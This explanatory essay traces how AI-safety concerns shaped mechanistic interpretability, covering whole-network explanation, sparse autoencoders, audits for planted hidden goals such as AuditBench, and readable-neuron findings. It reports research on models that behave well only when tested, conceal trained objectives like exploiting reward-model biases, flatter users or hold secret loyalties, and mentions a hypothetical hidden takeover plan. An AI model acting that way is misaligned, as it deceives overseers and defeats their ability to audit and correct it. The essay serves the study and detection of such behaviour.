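| Who was asking | Typical question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
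| Neuroscientists | Could the brain do the task this way? | A mechanism in a small network that fits brain recordings |
| Language researchers | Does the model follow grammar or use a shortcut? | The parts that carry the grammatical information, with a test that they matter |
| Companies | How can we stop this fault? | A detector or correction that works |
| Safety researchers | Could the model be hiding a dangerous goal? | An account complete enough to rule one out |

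Researchers can answer a question about how a model handles grammar by testing one mechanism well, but they can rule out a hidden goal only by making a claim about everything in the model. If they understand a random 90% of a model's mechanisms and one mechanism is dangerous, they still have a 10% chance of missing it.

### Why deception calls for a look inside

Ordinary testing works well on a model that behaves the same way everywhere. If it misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, 3,000 test conversations have a 95% chance of catching it. But a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well during those tests can pass any number of tests. Amodei therefore hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, even if the model behaved well during tests.

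He also saw interpretability as a source of evidence about AI risk, which someone who only wanted to know how networks process language would not need. In 2025 he conceded that nobody had solid real-world proof of models deceiving people or seeking power, and that some people found the theoretical arguments laughable. Using interpretability to catch a model planning a deception would help settle the matter.

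Concern about AI safety could plausibly have led researchers to try to explain whole networks, search for features nobody expected, study the largest models in use, and audit models for hidden goals.

### Explaining a whole network

*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, said it was hard to certify a model as safe when nobody understood why the network's arithmetic produced its behaviour. The following year, a member of the team listed five more obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks on Anthropic's website.

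Researchers outside AI safety had already explained whole networks. Giles and Omlin extracted complete rules from networks in the 1990s, and Sussillo and Barak mapped every resting state they could find in a network that stored three bits. But they had chosen tasks simple enough to make this possible. The safety-motivated groups chose networks that other people had built to be useful, and kept trying to explain them completely for years after most of the neurons had proved uninterpretable.

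Some university researchers, including Atticus Geiger, set a different, stricter standard and want a complete causal path from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads fall short of this, because a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from there to a prediction. A researcher could meet Geiger's standard for one behaviour while knowing nothing about the rest of the model. But an auditor needs to cover the whole model, and that requirement does seem to come from the worry about hidden goals.

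### Looking for what nobody expected

A researcher training a probe has to decide what to look for and label examples of it. Nobody can list every way a model might go wrong, so people who worry about hidden goals prefer methods that don't need such a list.

The safety community has only a weak claim to this idea. Barez and colleagues report that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks and came across some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In 2021, Yun's group learned a dictionary for BERT without labels. The team that studied AlphaZero looked for chess concepts that people did not have.

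Safety-motivated researchers did search on a far larger scale, but the results were less stable than they had hoped. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A list of features that changes depending on who compiles it can still help scientists form hypotheses, but it is a poor basis for auditing a model.

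### Large models in use

Small models take few resources to study, but a reassuring result about one doesn't show that a much larger product is safe. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted Anthropic's description of its Claude 3 Sonnet study as the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. It also noted that each model might need its own catalogue of features. A company that audits its products has to start again with every release, whereas the *Distill* group could spend years on InceptionV1.

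Google DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model, in 2023. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe the results as mixed. DeepMind's researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components explained less when the question's format changed slightly.

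Meta's researchers examined the neurons of a 66-billion-parameter model in the same year, and safety was not their main reason. So anyone with access to a large model could have looked inside it. The safety motive seems to have mattered more in sustaining the work, because it gave people at Anthropic a reason to keep studying models they could sell without understanding them.

### Auditing for a planted goal

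The OpenAI team's 2019 auditing game used an image classifier. In 2025 Samuel Marks, who had earlier worked in Bau's laboratory with Open Philanthropy's support, ran a harder version at Anthropic with a large group of colleagues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes the design.

A "red team" trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second network that scores answers during training. For example, if a reward model gave higher marks to any answer that ended with a compliment, the language model would learn to add compliments whether or not they helped anyone. "Blue teams" who didn't know the objective then had to find it, using conversations with the model, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

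Three of the four blue teams succeeded, and the one without access to the training data failed. Amodei stresses that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. But they may not have needed the tools, since anyone with samples of the training data could search them for signs of the objective. A company auditing its own model has this data, but an outside auditor often won't.

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator and 56 models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the copies not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its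 10 final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The investigator steers the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

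None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that look inside helped with some of the easier targets. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in secrecy. They helped little on harder targets and sometimes made results worse. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of target.

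This result is disappointing for research that many people justified by the need to find hidden goals. But the investigator was part of the problem. Some tools gave accurate hints when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, yet didn't help in the investigation because the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell the hints from noise or didn't turn them into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

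Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the behaviour into a model. It is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours would also find those that arise by themselves.

Of the four possible additions, auditing for hidden goals most clearly came from the safety motive. A linguist has little reason to train a model to conceal its goals and then ask several teams to uncover them. Computer-security researchers might have developed something similar, because they plant backdoors in networks to test ways of detecting them. But a backdoor is usually a fixed response to a trigger, which is simpler than an objective that a model pursues in many situations.

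### The price of a separate community

People who came to interpretability through AI safety often knew little about earlier research on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 this community mostly shared its results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know the community was growing, and its members may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

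Some of this isolation came directly from worry about AI. A few people in the safety community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help others build more dangerous systems. But vision researchers who moved to language models would have been newcomers at language conferences regardless of their motives. The main conferences' rules on posting papers online before review also discouraged them from submitting.

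The two communities quarrelled once the newcomers began publishing in academic venues. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was that time of year again, when people reinvented probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the newcomers were repeating old debates as well as old methods, including the debate over whether a correlation shows that a model uses a piece of information.

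Rediscovery wastes some effort, but missing the lessons that came with the original discovery does more harm. By 2019, language researchers had learned that a probe could appear to extract information even from random representations. Common measures of sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since they don't reliably distinguish what a network has learned from patterns that also appear in an untrained one. Someone might have checked for this earlier if the communities had been in closer contact.

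The newcomers repeated some old work, but they also added to it. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable roles, while Anthropic's account of induction heads explained how two heads worked together, which excited language researchers. By 2024 established language researchers were speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and Barez and colleagues describe the formerly scattered communities as increasingly converging under that name. The isolation probably led to a few years of duplicated effort, but that is a small loss if, as Saphra and Wiegreffe believe, the newcomers also made the field popular.

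Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues made a broader criticism in a 2023 survey of more than 300 works on the inner parts of neural networks. They judged interpretability research to be largely unproductive, and wanted tools that engineers could use to diagnose and fix faults, along with benchmarks to compare those tools. Their criticism covered universities as well as the safety community, so it doesn't count specifically against the safety motive. Safety researchers have since built this kind of benchmark, AuditBench, although its results partly support the survey's doubts.

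### Whether reverse-engineering was the right goal

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the goal itself, arguing in their AI Frontiers essay that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but people can only use short explanations. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

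Some critics of mechanistic interpretability would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach known as representation engineering. The goal is to find and adjust broad properties such as honesty without tracing each step of the computation. They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability, given its disappointing record.

The argument about size is weaker than it seems. Programmers maintain software too large for anyone to hold in mind at once by looking up the parts they need, and AI systems can search an explanation far too long for a person to read. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a hidden goal may well be a rare case.

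Their list of failures also goes beyond their target, since it includes saliency maps, which the circuits programme was meant to improve on. Representation engineering has problems too. Hendrycks co-authored the paper that Belinkov accused of ignoring earlier work.

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, so this is mostly a disagreement among people who share the same fear. Concern about AI does not by itself lead anyone to study circuits. The field's direction also depended on Olah's preference for complete explanations and Anthropic's willingness to fund that work.

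### The practical turn of 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' messages, and the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline.

An autoencoder can easily lose information that matters for such a task. A probe multiplies a model's activations *x* by a list of weights *w* to get a score. If the probe sees only the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂, the score changes by

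w · x − w · x̂ = w · (x − x̂)

Suppose, for illustration, that harmful intent raises the score from 0 to 3 and the probe warns above 2. If the autoencoder preserves only half the signal, the score is 1.5 and the probe misses the message. Losses like this are plausible, since Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained.

Other tests were also discouraging. Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, writes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts in language models. He observes that researchers who work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, have also had setbacks but carried on without declaring their field in crisis. The reactions probably differed partly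 because many interpretability researchers had hoped for a nearly complete account of a model. By that standard, a method that explained part of a model and did worse than a probe looked like a failure.

Google DeepMind's team turned to measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem, and it now tries simple methods first. Barez and colleagues call this the "pragmatic" approach, in contrast to the "ambitious" one, which seeks complete understanding. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda argued against his earlier view that interpretability was the reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI.

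The change weakens the claim that the safety motive gave the field better methods. A safety-motivated team that wants the cheapest working detector uses much the same methods that commercial demand would probably have produced, though it still applies them to different problems.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

Cammarata's findings at Goodfire raise the possibility that sparse autoencoders were a detour. In his essay, Cammarata says researchers began by studying neurons directly, then trained a second model to extract features when the neurons seemed hopelessly tangled. He thinks researchers can now return to the neurons. IBTimes UK reported that in his audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were still unexplained.

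Many neurons make sense only after some investigation. In an example thezvi quotes, a neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters from web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1. The *Distill* group had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. If so, some of the confusion that led the field to superposition came from flaws in the one network that Olah's team had chosen to study in depth.

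#### Comparing 1.7% with 90%

The two best-known figures for readable neurons come from different models and tests. One is from 2023, when Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI system describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites their result that for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the description accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation.

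The 2026 audit tested whether a neuron has one main function, allowing for minor related ones and ignoring some weak activations. A neuron's strong activations might all come from one subject, while its many weak ones are scattered. If a description of that subject accounted for 40% of the variation in the neuron's activations, the neuron would fail the 2023 test but could easily pass the 2026 one.

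A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools and the looser standard must each explain part of the rise, but the figures don't show how much. Nanda thinks several of Cammarata's examples still have more than one meaning, and IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

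Two later studies support Cammarata's main idea. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, found that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. Cammarata is one of its authors, so it isn't independent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

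One of their neurons adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what activates this neuron would see two unrelated subjects and miss that its effect is the same. Interpretability researchers mostly labelled neurons by what activated them, even though Lehky and Sejnowski had warned against this in 1988.

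#### What readable neurons would be worth

If Cammarata is right, the safety community caused the detour. Its interest in a complete list of features made superposition look like the main obstacle, and because the community was large, many people worked on the same solution. The community would also have found the way back, since Cammarata came from the original circuits team and is still pursuing its aim of explaining a whole network. He argues that each neuron someone understands makes the others easier to interpret, so mapping everything may be easier than searching for "deception" alone.

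His results also bear on how long the field would have taken to catch up without safety funding. The *Distill* group spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, whereas Cammarata used modern AI tools, and Hyperdimensional predicts that AI agents will do much of this work in future. Researchers who started late, with these tools and better-designed networks, might have made the same progress much faster and with less confusion.

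Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that readable neurons can help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that have had further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Nanda doubts that readable neurons could ever provide a guarantee. He imagines that a harmless-looking neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve many more than two. Unlike a neuroscientist or a linguist, an auditor looking for a hidden goal could not call Cammarata's map a great success without checking such combinations.
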